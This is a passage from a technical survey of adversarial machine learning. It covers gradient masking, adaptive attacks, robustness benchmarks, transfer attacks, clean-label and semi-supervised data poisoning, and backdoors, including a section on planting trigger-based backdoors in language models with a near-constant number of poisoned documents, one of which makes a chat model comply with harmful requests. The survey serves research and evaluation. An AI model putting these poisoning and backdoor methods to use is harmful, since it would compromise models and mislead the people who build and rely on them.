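PGD relies on a useful gradient to find adversarial examples. *Gradient masking* occurs when a defence removes or corrupts that gradient without removing the adversarial examples.

This can happen through simple arithmetic. A classifier computes a score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities p. The gradient of the usual loss is

∇L = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i,

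where y is the true class and the sum is over the wrong classes. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 changes no label, but it pushes p_y so close to 1 that every coefficient in the formula is almost zero. The computer then rounds the gradient to exactly zero, and PGD stays where it is. Croce and Hein found a published defence in which the gradient vanished for almost every pixel. Dividing its scores by a constant was enough to make PGD far more effective.

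They also proposed a loss that such scaling cannot affect:

−(z_y − largest wrong score) / (largest score − third-largest score).

One defended network kept 89.48 per cent accuracy against the paper's improved version of PGD with the usual loss, but its accuracy fell to 0 per cent when the attack used a variant of the new loss that targets particular wrong classes.

Gradient masking was common among published defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine uncertified defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as robust against white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

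One of the seven, *thermometer encoding*, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The encoding changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for an attack to follow. The attackers ran the real network forwards but replaced the jumps with a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient. The defence's designers had combined it with adversarial training and reported 80 per cent accuracy. The new attack lowered this to 30 per cent, well below what adversarial training achieves alone.

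Another defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its designers' strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8 per cent, and they called a broader attack computationally impossible. Other attackers later reduced accuracy to 0.0 per cent by averaging the gradient over many random resizings, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

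The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training, and the attackers could not reduce the accuracy of either defence below what its designers had claimed.

An experimenter should suspect that the gradients are unreliable if a single-step attack works better than a multi-step one, if random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none, or if accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change the image without limit. The absence of these signs does not prove that the gradients are reliable.

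### Attacks made for one defence

An attacker designs an *adaptive attack* after studying the complete defence. By 2020, nearly all papers that proposed a defence included one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they selected from three leading conferences. They fixed the selection before they knew the results, but they chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so their success rate is not an estimate for defences in general.

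One defence kept only the largest outputs in each layer and set the rest to zero. This made the loss a series of small plateaus with sudden jumps between them, so the gradient on one plateau could not be used to predict the loss on the next. The attackers averaged gradients over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image, which recovered the overall slope. Accuracy fell from a claimed 50.0 per cent to 0.16 per cent.

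Another defence combined several networks through an error-correcting code. Its designers reported nearly 40 per cent accuracy when every pixel could move by half of its full range. An attacker with that much freedom can turn every picture the same uniform grey, so a ten-class classifier would be right only about one time in ten. The designers' graph therefore showed that their attack had failed, but they took it as evidence that gradients were not masked. At the much smaller limit of 0.031, the new attack lowered accuracy from 57 per cent to under 5 per cent.

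Detectors did no better. One statistical test for adversarial examples had a claimed detection rate of 71.4 per cent, but it caught none of the examples that attackers designed to get scores typical of ordinary images.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences using only known techniques, but no single strategy would have worked on all of them. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

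*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) divides earlier adaptive attacks into reusable parts: attack algorithms and their settings, loss functions, and ways of removing or replacing a layer that blocks the gradient. The program tries combinations on a small sample of images, keeps the best, and then looks for another attack that works on the images where the first one failed. It was run on 24 defences, and on ten of them it found adversarial examples for 3.0 to 50.8 per cent more of the test images than AutoAttack did.

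How much the search improved on AutoAttack depended on the type of defence and the computing time allowed. For five of the best adversarially trained networks of the time, the two results differed by at most 0.08 percentage points. These networks may be that robust, or the search may have lacked the components to build a stronger attack, since every attack it found for them was a variation on PGD. On an adversarially trained version of the plateau defence, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 64.91 per cent and the search reduced it to 63.56. With a longer time limit for each image, the search found an attack that took 38 hours to run instead of under two and reduced accuracy to 17.70 per cent, which showed that the earlier result had overstated the defence's robustness.

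Yao and colleagues leave inventing new kinds of attack to human experts. Language models can now do some of the other work, such as reading a defence's code and adapting an attack to it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, built an agent that broke 75 per cent of defences written as exercises but only 13 per cent of those from real research code. A stronger model broke 54 per cent of the exercises and 21 per cent of the real defences. Those scores are from March 2025 and are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

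### Standard tests in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack became the usual minimum test for a new defence. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth is the gradient-free search that did best on MNIST. In the original study, AutoAttack lowered accuracy below the designers' reported figures for all but one of 49 networks without random components. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks, and more than 30 for eight of them. In the exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken 180 restarts.

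The public leaderboard RobustBench lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack beside its lowest known accuracy. Its organisers also invite adaptive attacks, because designers may otherwise fit their defences to AutoAttack. The leaderboard covered more than 120 defences by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Carlini quotes a 2023 entry from the leaderboard with 93.27 per cent accuracy on unaltered images and 71.07 per cent under attack. Its designers had added 50 million synthetic images to the training data.

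*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack was still the benchmark's standard tool in September 2026, but several recent papers question how much a single score means. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out that AutoAttack does not show how close it has come to the worst case. High accuracy may therefore reflect either a strong defence or a weak attack.

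Their alternative looks for the smallest change to each image that fools the network, which gives accuracy at every limit on the size of the change instead of just one. They assembled sets of attacks using 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others. With the largest computing budget, their sets matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 networks when the limit applied to the largest change in any pixel, and on 12 when it applied to the straight-line distance between images.

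The improvement under the first limit was small. Scionis and colleagues score attacks on an index where 100 means matching the best result from their whole pool on every image, and AutoAttack already scored between 98.3 and 99.7 on the 13 networks. This is good evidence that AutoAttack misses little that other known attacks would find, but it doesn't show what unknown attacks might find. Exact methods can prove that a change is the smallest possible, but only for much smaller networks.

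The choice of limit had a larger effect. When Scionis and colleagues varied the permitted straight-line distance, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. A claim that a network is the most robust is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the size and type of change to the input.

Other recent work finds problems in how researchers run the tests. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) stresses that accuracy under PGD is sensitive to settings and implementation details, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* identifies mismatched models and unequal computing budgets as further problems. *Auto-ART* (2026) reviews evidence that TRADES, a well-established variant of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings. It also discusses how earlier tests exaggerated the robustness of defences that clean an image with a generative model before classifying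 it, because those tests used faulty gradients and only one random cleaning per image.

Adversarial training remains the defence with the best record. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it is still effective in experiments, but it scales poorly to large models and gives weak protection against types of input change that the training did not include.

### Attacking a network nobody has tested

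In a *transfer attack*, the attacker computes a change to the input on a surrogate network and hopes that it also fools the victim network. The adversarial examples already found do not prove that the attack transfers, because that claim is about networks the attacker has not tested.

Mądry and colleagues measured how well attacks transfer to their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The table gives the network's accuracy in per cent, which was 87.3 on unaltered images. The attack in the last column uses a loss that compares the score of the true class with the highest score among the wrong classes.

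| Network used to compute the change | One step | PGD, 7 steps | PGD with the score-difference loss, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim itself | 56.1 | 50.0 | 46.8 |
| A retrained copy of the victim | 67.0 | 64.2 | 78.7 |
| A copy trained only on unaltered images | 85.6 | 86.0 | – |

Seven steps of PGD lowered the victim's accuracy by 37.3 percentage points when the attacker computed the altered inputs on the victim itself, by 23.1 points when they were computed on a retrained copy, and by 1.3 points when they were computed on a copy with ordinary training. All three networks had the same architecture, so an attacker who guessed the architecture correctly but not the training method would have barely reduced the victim's accuracy.

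Success against the surrogate also did not reliably predict success against the victim. The attack in the last column was the strongest of the three when crafted directly on the victim, but by far the weakest when crafted on a retrained copy. It may have relied more on one particular set of weights, though the experiment does not test this.

Each row of the table describes one surrogate and one victim. The percentages are averages over many images, but they do not measure how much the result would vary across victims, which an attacker facing an unknown network needs to know. On MNIST, transferred attacks did little damage. Accuracy fell from 98.8 per cent on unaltered images to between 95.4 and 97.0 per cent, whether the surrogate was a retrained copy or had a different architecture.

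According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually cannot refute a defence that claims less than about 50 per cent accuracy. The designers of the plateau defence relied on transfer attacks as their strongest test without access to the weights, and these did not reveal that accuracy could fall to 0.16 per cent.

A transfer attack can also be more effective than a weak white-box attack. Before anyone had broken thermometer encoding, its designers reported 80 per cent accuracy under their white-box attack, but only 67 per cent on examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network. The gap was a sign that the gradients were masked.

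## Experiments with poisoned labelled data

An attacker who poisons training data must fool a network that has not been trained yet. In the first successful attacks on deep networks, the victim started from weights that the attacker also had, so the attacker knew much of the network in advance. Later experiments removed this advantage, and some tested published attacks under conditions that the attacks' inventors had not chosen.

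### Feature collision

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) begins with *transfer learning*, in which the victim takes a network that somebody else has trained, freezes every layer except the last, and trains the last layer on new data. The frozen layers turn each image into a list of numbers, called its *features*, and the last layer draws a boundary between the classes in feature space.

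The attacker chooses a target t, such as a photograph of a fish, and a base image b from another class, such as a dog. Writing φ(x) for the features of an image x, the attacker then searches for the x that minimises

‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term makes the features of x match those of the fish, and the second keeps x looking like the dog. A person who checks x labels it "dog". To classify x correctly, the last layer has to move its boundary so that x falls on the dog side. The fish photograph has almost the same features, so it usually ends up there too.

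In the main test, Shafahi and colleagues attacked InceptionV3, an image classifier whose last layer had been retrained on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. They repeated the attack with each of 1,099 test images as the target, using one poisoned image each time. Every attack succeeded, and accuracy on other images fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. The last layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 examples, so it could fit all of them exactly, which explains why the poisoned image always got its training label. Whether the target gets the same label depends on how close its features are to those of the poisoned image. Shafahi and colleagues warn that 100 per cent success is not generally possible in transfer learning.

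The attack was much harder when the victim trained all the layers of its network, a small version of AlexNet pretrained on CIFAR-10. A single poisoned image failed because training changed the early layers until the poison's features were back among those of its own class and no longer close to the target's. To prevent this, the attackers made 50 poisoned images, 0.1 per cent of the training set, from different base images and blended the target into each at 30 per cent opacity. With birds as targets and dogs as bases, about 60 per cent of 30 random trials succeeded.

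### Poisoning a network trained from scratch

Poisoning is harder when the victim starts training from random weights. *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first clean-label poisoning of deep networks in this setting. It used unrolling, averaged over many models, which took a lot of computing. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) calculate that one such attack took as much computing as 8,893 passes through the training data.

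Their own attack is gradient matching. The attacker minimises

1 − cos(angle between g and h),

where g is the gradient that the target picture would produce if it were in the training set with the wrong label, and h is the sum of the gradients from the poisoned images. This needs only one trained network. Geiping and colleagues poisoned ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, in under four hours on a graphics processor, and estimate that *MetaPoison* would have needed more than 500 days. They prove that the attack makes progress while the gradients stay aligned and the training steps are small enough, but the evidence that the gradients do stay aligned is experimental.

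In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacker knew the victim's architecture but not its starting weights or the order of the data. The attacker could alter 1 per cent of the training images, changing each pixel by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. Geiping and colleagues chose ten random targets, made a poisoned dataset for each, and trained eight new networks on each dataset. Against ResNet-18, gradient matching succeeded in 90 per cent of runs, compared with 42.5 per cent for *MetaPoison* and 1.25 per cent for feature collision.

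Trainers often shift and mirror their images at random, which is called *augmentation*. An attack that ignored this succeeded in all 80 runs when the victim did not augment the data, but in only 32.5 per cent when the victim did. When the attackers included random shifts and mirroring in their own calculation, the success rate recovered to 91.25 per cent.

On ImageNet they trained only one victim model for each of ten targets. With 0.05 per cent of the images poisoned and pixel changes of at most 8, the attack succeeded on eight of the ten targets. They also attacked Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model on uploaded data without revealing its architecture. This test used one target, with 0.1 per cent of the images poisoned and pixel changes of up to 32. The attacker's label was the model's first choice in one of five training runs and among its top five choices in all of them.

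### Lowering accuracy on everything

Indiscriminate poisoning of deep networks has had weaker results, probably because it has to overcome the influence of the clean data almost everywhere, while a targeted attack has to change the network's behaviour around only one picture.

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, trained a second network to produce the poison. This network altered labelled training images but kept their labels. They updated it using the implicit gradient and trained a model of the victim for 20 steps between updates. They then trained a new victim from scratch on both the clean and poisoned data. The poisoned data was 3 per cent of the size of the clean training set.

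Earlier attacks looked stronger partly because researchers tested them on small datasets. The attack by Muñoz-González and colleagues worked on a sample of 1,000 MNIST digits, but on the full training set it took 239 hours to lower a small network's accuracy by 0.37 percentage points. The new attack lowered it by 1.50 points in 15 hours. It also lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.54 points, with a standard deviation of 0.03 over three runs.

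Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, found that the losses were this small partly because attackers had searched badly for poison. They first altered a trained network's weights directly to find weights that classify badly. They then searched for poison that makes the total training gradient as close to zero as possible at those weights, so that training would stop if it reached them. The table compares the two attacks at a budget of 3 per cent, with losses in percentage points.

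| Victim and dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | Loss, 2022 attack | Loss, 2023 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35 | 2.79 | 22.97 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13 | 1.11 | 9.55 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95 | 5.54 | 13.73 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.65 | 4.42 | 13.22 |

The 2023 attack could give its poisoned MNIST images pixel values outside the range found in real ones, which a real attacker might not be able to do. When the experimenters clipped these values, the convolutional network's loss fell from 9.55 points to 5.87, still about five times the loss from the older attack. They also gave every victim the same random seed, so the results do not show how much the damage varies between training runs. Neither a zero gradient at the chosen weights nor the paper's theory of how much poison a given set of weights requires guarantees that training will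 reach those weights.

### The same attacks under other conditions

By 2020, researchers had published several attacks with high success rates, each tested in its own way. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) rebuilt four of these tests and then changed one condition at a time.

The four attacks were feature collision, *convex polytope* and two backdoors. Convex polytope makes several poisoned images whose features surround those of the target. The *clean-label backdoor* adds a small patch to images that the attacker has already made hard to classify. The *hidden-trigger backdoor* makes ordinary-looking images whose features match those of images with the patch, so the patch never appears in the training data.

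Each experiment had 100 trials, each with a randomly chosen target and classes. The table gives success rates in per cent. Brackets mark cases where the original setting already met the condition.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| SGD with normalised, augmented data | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
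| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4 | (88) | 80 | 18 |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Pre-training on a different dataset | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Victim's architecture unknown | 4 | 16 | (86) | 2 |
| Target picture mirrored | 7 | 40 | – | – |

The paper's main text gives 19.09 per cent instead of 12 per cent for convex polytope with SGD and augmentation, but the drop is large either way.

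The high success rates in the first row confirm that the attacks worked in settings like the original ones. But the other rows mostly describe what an ordinary victim would do anyway, such as using a common architecture or augmenting the data. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92 per cent against an AlexNet variant that few people would deploy to 4 per cent against ResNet-18. Convex polytope, however, did better when the victim had pre-trained on different data.

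The low figures don't show that the attacks are beyond repair. Augmentation nearly defeated gradient matching too, until its designers took it into account.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied the size of the training set while keeping 1 per cent of it poisoned. As the set grew from 500 images to 50,000, the convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100 to 26 per cent, while the clean-label backdoor attack's rose from 6 to 92 per cent.

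Their standard benchmark gives every attack the same limits, including pixel changes of at most 8. For victims trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, the four attacks above averaged less than 3 per cent success across three architectures. Gradient matching averaged 26 per cent. It succeeded in 45 per cent of trials on ResNet-18, the architecture used to make the poison, but only 25 per cent on MobileNetV2 and 8 per cent on VGG11. On the same benchmark, Geiping and colleagues made the poison using all three architectures together, which raised the success rate on VGG11 to 35 per cent.

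### What a success rate can support

Many of these success rates come from few trials. A *95 per cent confidence interval* shows how far the true rate could plausibly be from the measured one. The exact version excludes any true rate that would give less than a 2.5 per cent chance of the observed result or a more extreme one in the same direction.

Take the eight successes on ten ImageNet targets. If the true rate were 44 per cent, eight or more successes would occur about 2.5 per cent of the time. If it were 97 per cent, eight or fewer would be about as rare. The interval therefore runs from about 44 to 97 per cent. When all n trials succeed, the lower limit L satisfies

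Lⁿ = 0.025.

| Successes | 95% interval for the true rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.5 to 72 |
| 8 of 10 | 44 to 97 |
| 18 of 30 | 41 to 77 |
| 10 of 10 | 69 to 100 |
| 100 of 100 | 96 to 100 |

The first row is the AutoML test, which shows that the attack can work on a commercial service but gives almost no evidence of how often it works. The third row is the *Poison Frogs* result for a victim that trains all its layers.

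These calculations assume independent trials, but runs that share a target are not independent. Geiping and colleagues report a standard error of 12.27 points for their success rate of 32.5 per cent, whereas 80 independent runs would have given an error of only 5.2 points. The runs on any one target tended to succeed or fail together, so the 80 runs were equivalent to only about 15 independent ones. The same problem affects their 100 per cent success rate without augmentation, for which they report a standard error of zero. The true rate could be as low as 69 per cent if each of the ten targets counts as one trial, compared with 95 per cent if all 80 runs count separately.

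Some successes may also have causes other than the poison. Xu and colleagues examined 9,000 pairs of a target and a wrong label, and excluded 1,135 because a clean model already assigned the target that label.

More trials narrow the confidence interval, but it applies only to the kinds of seeds, targets and victims that the experimenter sampled. In one part of the standard benchmark, where the attacker had access to the victim's frozen layers, an attack called Bullseye Polytope succeeded in all 100 trials on TinyImageNet, so its true success rate in that setting is probably above 96 per cent. The same attack succeeded 10.5 per cent of the time against two architectures that the attacker had not seen.

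The choice of targets can matter as much. In a small test on the VGG-13 network, Xu and colleagues found an even wider gap between easy and hard pictures than in their main experiments. Gradient matching always succeeded against the easy pictures, but against the hard ones it succeeded in only 9.4 per cent of runs for one wrong label and 21.9 per cent for another.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

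Developers train larger language models on more text, so poisoning a fixed percentage of it comes to mean poisoning an enormous number of documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, for eight combinations of model size and data, ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data for each combination, and trained every configuration with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

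Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make models write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. To test this, the experimenters had the models continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the *perplexity* (unpredictability) of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

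The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 or 500 it worked at every model size, and the increase in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at similar points in training, when they had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text.

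Three seeds are too few to establish reliability for any one configuration, because three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29 per cent. The stronger evidence comes from the results across sizes. All 24 runs at 250 documents succeeded, which puts the chance of success above about 86 per cent if it was the same for every run.

The results also leave room for the required number to grow slowly. It lay somewhere between 100 and 250 in every configuration, so it could have risen by a factor of up to 2.5 while the training data grew by a factor of about 43. If the number needed grows as a power of the amount of data, that power is at most

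log 2.5 / log 43 ≈ 0.24.

If the trend continued, an attack on a model trained on 100 times as much text would need at most about three times as many poisoned documents, still a tiny share of the data. But this extrapolates from measurements, and no theorem guarantees that the trend continues in larger models.

Souly and colleagues found similar behaviour in two further experiments. In the first, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, although the attack needed more when they were concentrated in fewer batches. In the second, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples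 as with 1,000. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5-turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

Souly and colleagues note that they tested a narrow set of backdoors and that more complex behaviour may need more poisoned data. Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor. They do not claim to have demonstrated a complete attack, because their experiments do not show that a backdoor planted in pre-training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

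*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) considers whether poisoning could make an AI agent leak data. It concludes that the 250-document result makes such an attack more plausible but does not prove that it would work, because the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models and the poisoning only had to make models produce gibberish.

*PoisonForge* shows that the content of the poison can matter even when the number of examples is fixed. Its attacks used ten poisoned examples to make fine-tuned models insert a name, year or place into their answers to one kind of task. Mentioning the inserted item five times in each example, instead of once, roughly doubled the success rate. Models generalised differently depending on what the poison contained. After seeing seven years, they produced an average of 39 different years, most of which were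 not in the poison. With names, they mostly repeated the two or three they had seen.

The image experiments are another reason not to treat the near-constant number as a general law. The convex polytope attack became less successful as the training set grew, even though the number of poisoned images rose in proportion, from 5 to 500. The two kinds of attack differ in many ways. One plausible explanation is that a rare trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in clean text, so more clean text does little to counteract the poison, whereas many clean photographs resemble the ordinary photograph targeted in an image attack and weaken the attack's effect.

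### Poisoning as protection

Some people poison data to protect it. *Image cloaking* tools slightly alter people's photographs before they post them, so that a face-recognition system trained on the altered photographs will fail to recognise those people in new ones. With *unlearnable data*, the owner alters the examples in a whole dataset so that a network trained on them performs badly on ordinary inputs.

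In both cases the person who needs protection is the attacker in the technical sense, and must succeed against trainers who have not yet chosen a network. Someone hiding from face recognition needs the poison to work every time, for as long as the photographs exist, whereas a criminal who poisons a dataset may accept a 50 per cent chance of success.

Protection also depends on how much of the training data the owner controls. Methods for making data unlearnable often alter the entire training set. In a 2023 comparison of indiscriminate attacks, Lu and colleagues tested a version of gradient matching, which other researchers had used to make data unlearnable. When half the training images were poisoned, the attack reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 9.80 points, from 94.95 to about 85 per cent. A trainer with another source of clean images would still have had a useful classifier.

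Timing also favours the trainer. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested two cloaking tools, Fawkes and LowKey, in 2022 and concluded that they give "a false sense of security", a criticism that Lu and colleagues repeat for unlearnable data. Newer face-recognition models could overcome cloaks made to fool older ones, so a trainer who had collected cloaked photographs could wait for a newer model. A trainer with access to the cloaking tool could instead use it immediately to make more cloaked photographs and train a model that resisted them. The owners could not respond by improving the cloak, because the trainer already had their pictures.

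## Attacks on semi-supervised learning

In semi-supervised learning, an attacker can insert poisoned examples into the unlabelled data more easily than into the labelled data, where someone checks the labels. The unlabelled data often comes from the web, and nobody has examined it closely. Checking all of it would take about as much work as labelling it, which is the work trainers use unlabelled data to avoid. However, the attacker cannot attach a label to an unlabelled image, and has to make the learner assign the wrong one.

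The evidence that these attacks work on deep networks is experimental. Some older semi-supervised learners are simple enough for an attacker to calculate the exact effect of a change, which makes it easier to see what prevents a proof for deep networks.

### How a network labels its own data

FixMatch, a widely studied method from 2020, trains on the labelled images in the usual way. It also does the following with each unlabelled image:

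1. Make a slightly changed copy, for example by mirroring or cropping the image, and run the network on it.
2. If the probability of the likeliest class is above a threshold, use that class as the pseudo-label. Otherwise, ignore the image for now.
3. Make a heavily distorted copy of the same image, and train the network to give it the pseudo-label.

Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, write the loss on a batch of unlabelled images as

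(1/Σmᵢ) · Σ mᵢ H( yᵢ*, f(S(uᵢ)) ),

where uᵢ is an unlabelled image, S is the heavy distortion, yᵢ* is the pseudo-label and H is the usual loss. The number mᵢ is 1 if the network's confidence is above the threshold and 0 if it is not. With a threshold of 0.95, an image that the network calls "bird" with probability 0.97 counts as a bird in that training step, and an image at 0.80 has no effect.

With 250 labelled CIFAR-10 images, FixMatch classifies about 95 per cent of test images correctly, compared with about 96 per cent for a similar network trained on all 50,000 labels.

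The attacker can influence a pseudo-label only through the content of the image. The network recomputes the label each time the image appears during training, so the label can change. A poisoned image has no effect until the network is confident about its label.

### A path from one label to another

The images that Carlini adds to the unlabelled pool are blends of a labelled picture x′, say of a bird, and the target picture x*:

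x = (1 − α)·x′ + α·x*,

with values of α spread between 0 and 1. On CIFAR-10, 0.1 per cent of the pool is 50 blends. The network soon learns the labelled bird. Blends with a small α look almost identical to it, so the network labels them "bird" with high confidence and starts training on them. This raises its confidence in the next blends along the path, and so on. In one run that Carlini recorded, the network learned the source picture within about ten passes through the data, and the wrong label reached the target at about the 80th. A single poisoned image near the boundary between the classes does not work, because the network gives it the correct label.

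Carlini ran the attack on the datasets CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and STL-10, which has 100,000 unlabelled photographs. The table gives the number of successes in eight trials for the three most accurate learning methods of the time, with 0.1 or 0.5 per cent of the unlabelled data poisoned.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.1% | CIFAR-10, 0.5% | SVHN, 0.1% | SVHN, 0.5% | STL-10, 0.1% | STL-10, 0.5% |
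|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 5 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| UDA | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6 | – | – |
| FixMatch | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

Overall, the attack succeeded in 67 per cent of trials at the lower budget and 91 per cent at the higher one. Carlini used the same randomly chosen pictures throughout the table, which makes the methods easier to compare but means the 64 trials at each budget are not independent.

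The attack's success depends heavily on the choice of pictures. Carlini trained 1,600 more models, one for each pairing of 40 source pictures with 40 targets, using half the unlabelled data and a quarter of the training time. The attack succeeded in 51 per cent of these runs. Some sources worked against almost any target and others against hardly any, and Carlini could not explain the difference or predict which pictures would make good sources.

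### Are better learners easier to poison?

Carlini also tested the attack against seven learning methods on CIFAR-10, with 250 labels and 0.2 per cent of the unlabelled pool poisoned. The attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time against MixMatch, UDA and FixMatch. It rarely succeeded against the four older methods, which reached only about 60 per cent accuracy, and never against one of these, Mean Teacher. Carlini hypothesises that better methods extract more information from unlabelled data, including the poisoned examples.

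The older methods differ from the newer ones in many ways besides accuracy, so Carlini tested the hypothesis by weakening the three newer methods, using a slightly smaller network and fewer training steps. Their accuracy fell to between 70 and 80 per cent, and the attack succeeded less often. This supports the hypothesis, but shorter training also gives the wrong label less time to spread along the path. Carlini attributes the low success rate in the 1,600-model experiment to reduced training, which could also explain part of the drop here.

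More accurate semi-supervised methods are more vulnerable to attack, but improving accuracy by adding labels does not have the same effect. Extra labels reduce how much the model must infer from unlabeled data. On CIFAR-10, the attack on MixMatch succeeded in five of eight trials with 40 labels and one of eight with 4,000. The attack on FixMatch succeeded in seven of eight trials with either number of labels.

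### Why Carlini relied on experiments

Attackers had used similar paths against clustering algorithms, which group data without labels. A few "bridge" points between two clusters can make the algorithm merge them, and researchers had mathematically derived near-optimal attacks on some of these algorithms. Carlini writes that the dynamics of SGD are "far more complicated" to analyse, so he had to rely on extensive experiments instead.

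Carlini tried three ways to calculate the best spacing for the blends. The first used binary search to decide where to add the next blend. The second started with 500 blends and removed them one at a time while the attack still worked, and the third measured how far the influence of a single blend reached. All three failed because the effect of one blend depends on which others are present. The searches got stuck on solutions that needed more poison than even spacing.

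Carlini compared eleven spacing rules. The best one put three times as many blends near the source as near the target, and succeeded in seven of eight trials at the 0.1 per cent budget. Uniform spacing succeeded in four. With so few trials, and the best rule picked from eleven, its lead over uniform spacing could be luck. A rule that put very few blends near the target failed all eight times. That failure is easier to explain, because the wrong label spread about nine-tenths of the way to the target and stopped.

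The attack succeeded in 24 of 48 trials when it used no source picture from the labelled set and poisoned 1 per cent of the pool. In the other 24, the network mislabelled the target, but not with the label the attacker wanted. This happened because a blend in the middle of the path crossed the confidence threshold with a third label, which then spread in both directions.

Carlini also found a way to detect the poison. During training, the model's predictions on the blended images change together, whereas its prediction on an ordinary image depends on many other images at once. A trainer can remove the blended images and train again, which doubles the training time. This defense detected every blended image in these experiments, but Carlini expects future attacks to evade it.

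### Backdoors in unlabelled data

Carlini's attack makes a model mislabel one picture, while a backdoor has to work on any picture with the trigger. The simplest way to plant a backdoor in labelled data is to add the trigger to pictures from many classes and give them all the attacker's label. In *Trojaning semi-supervised learning model via poisoning wild images on the web*, Feng and Li (2023) tried two attacks that use pictures from many classes on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images. Their success rates stayed at about 10 per cent, no better than random guessing, because the learners gradually assigned the poisoned pictures to their correct classes. Restricting one of the attacks to pictures from the target class raised its success rate to between 19 and 30 per cent.

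Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, had also concluded that the poison should come from the target class, and identified two more reasons why earlier backdoors failed. The heavy distortions in semi-supervised training often crop out or cover small triggers, and they destroy triggers made of finely tuned noise. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore used a faint, repetitive grid over the whole image, so that any surviving part contains some of the pattern.

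They added the grid to 100 pictures from one class of CIFAR-10, or 0.2 per cent of the training data. If the class is "horse", the network first learns what horses look like from clean labelled data, and gives the poisoned pictures the correct pseudo-label. It then trains on many pictures that share the grid and the label "horse". The grid is much easier to learn than the varied appearance of horses, so the network comes to rely on it.

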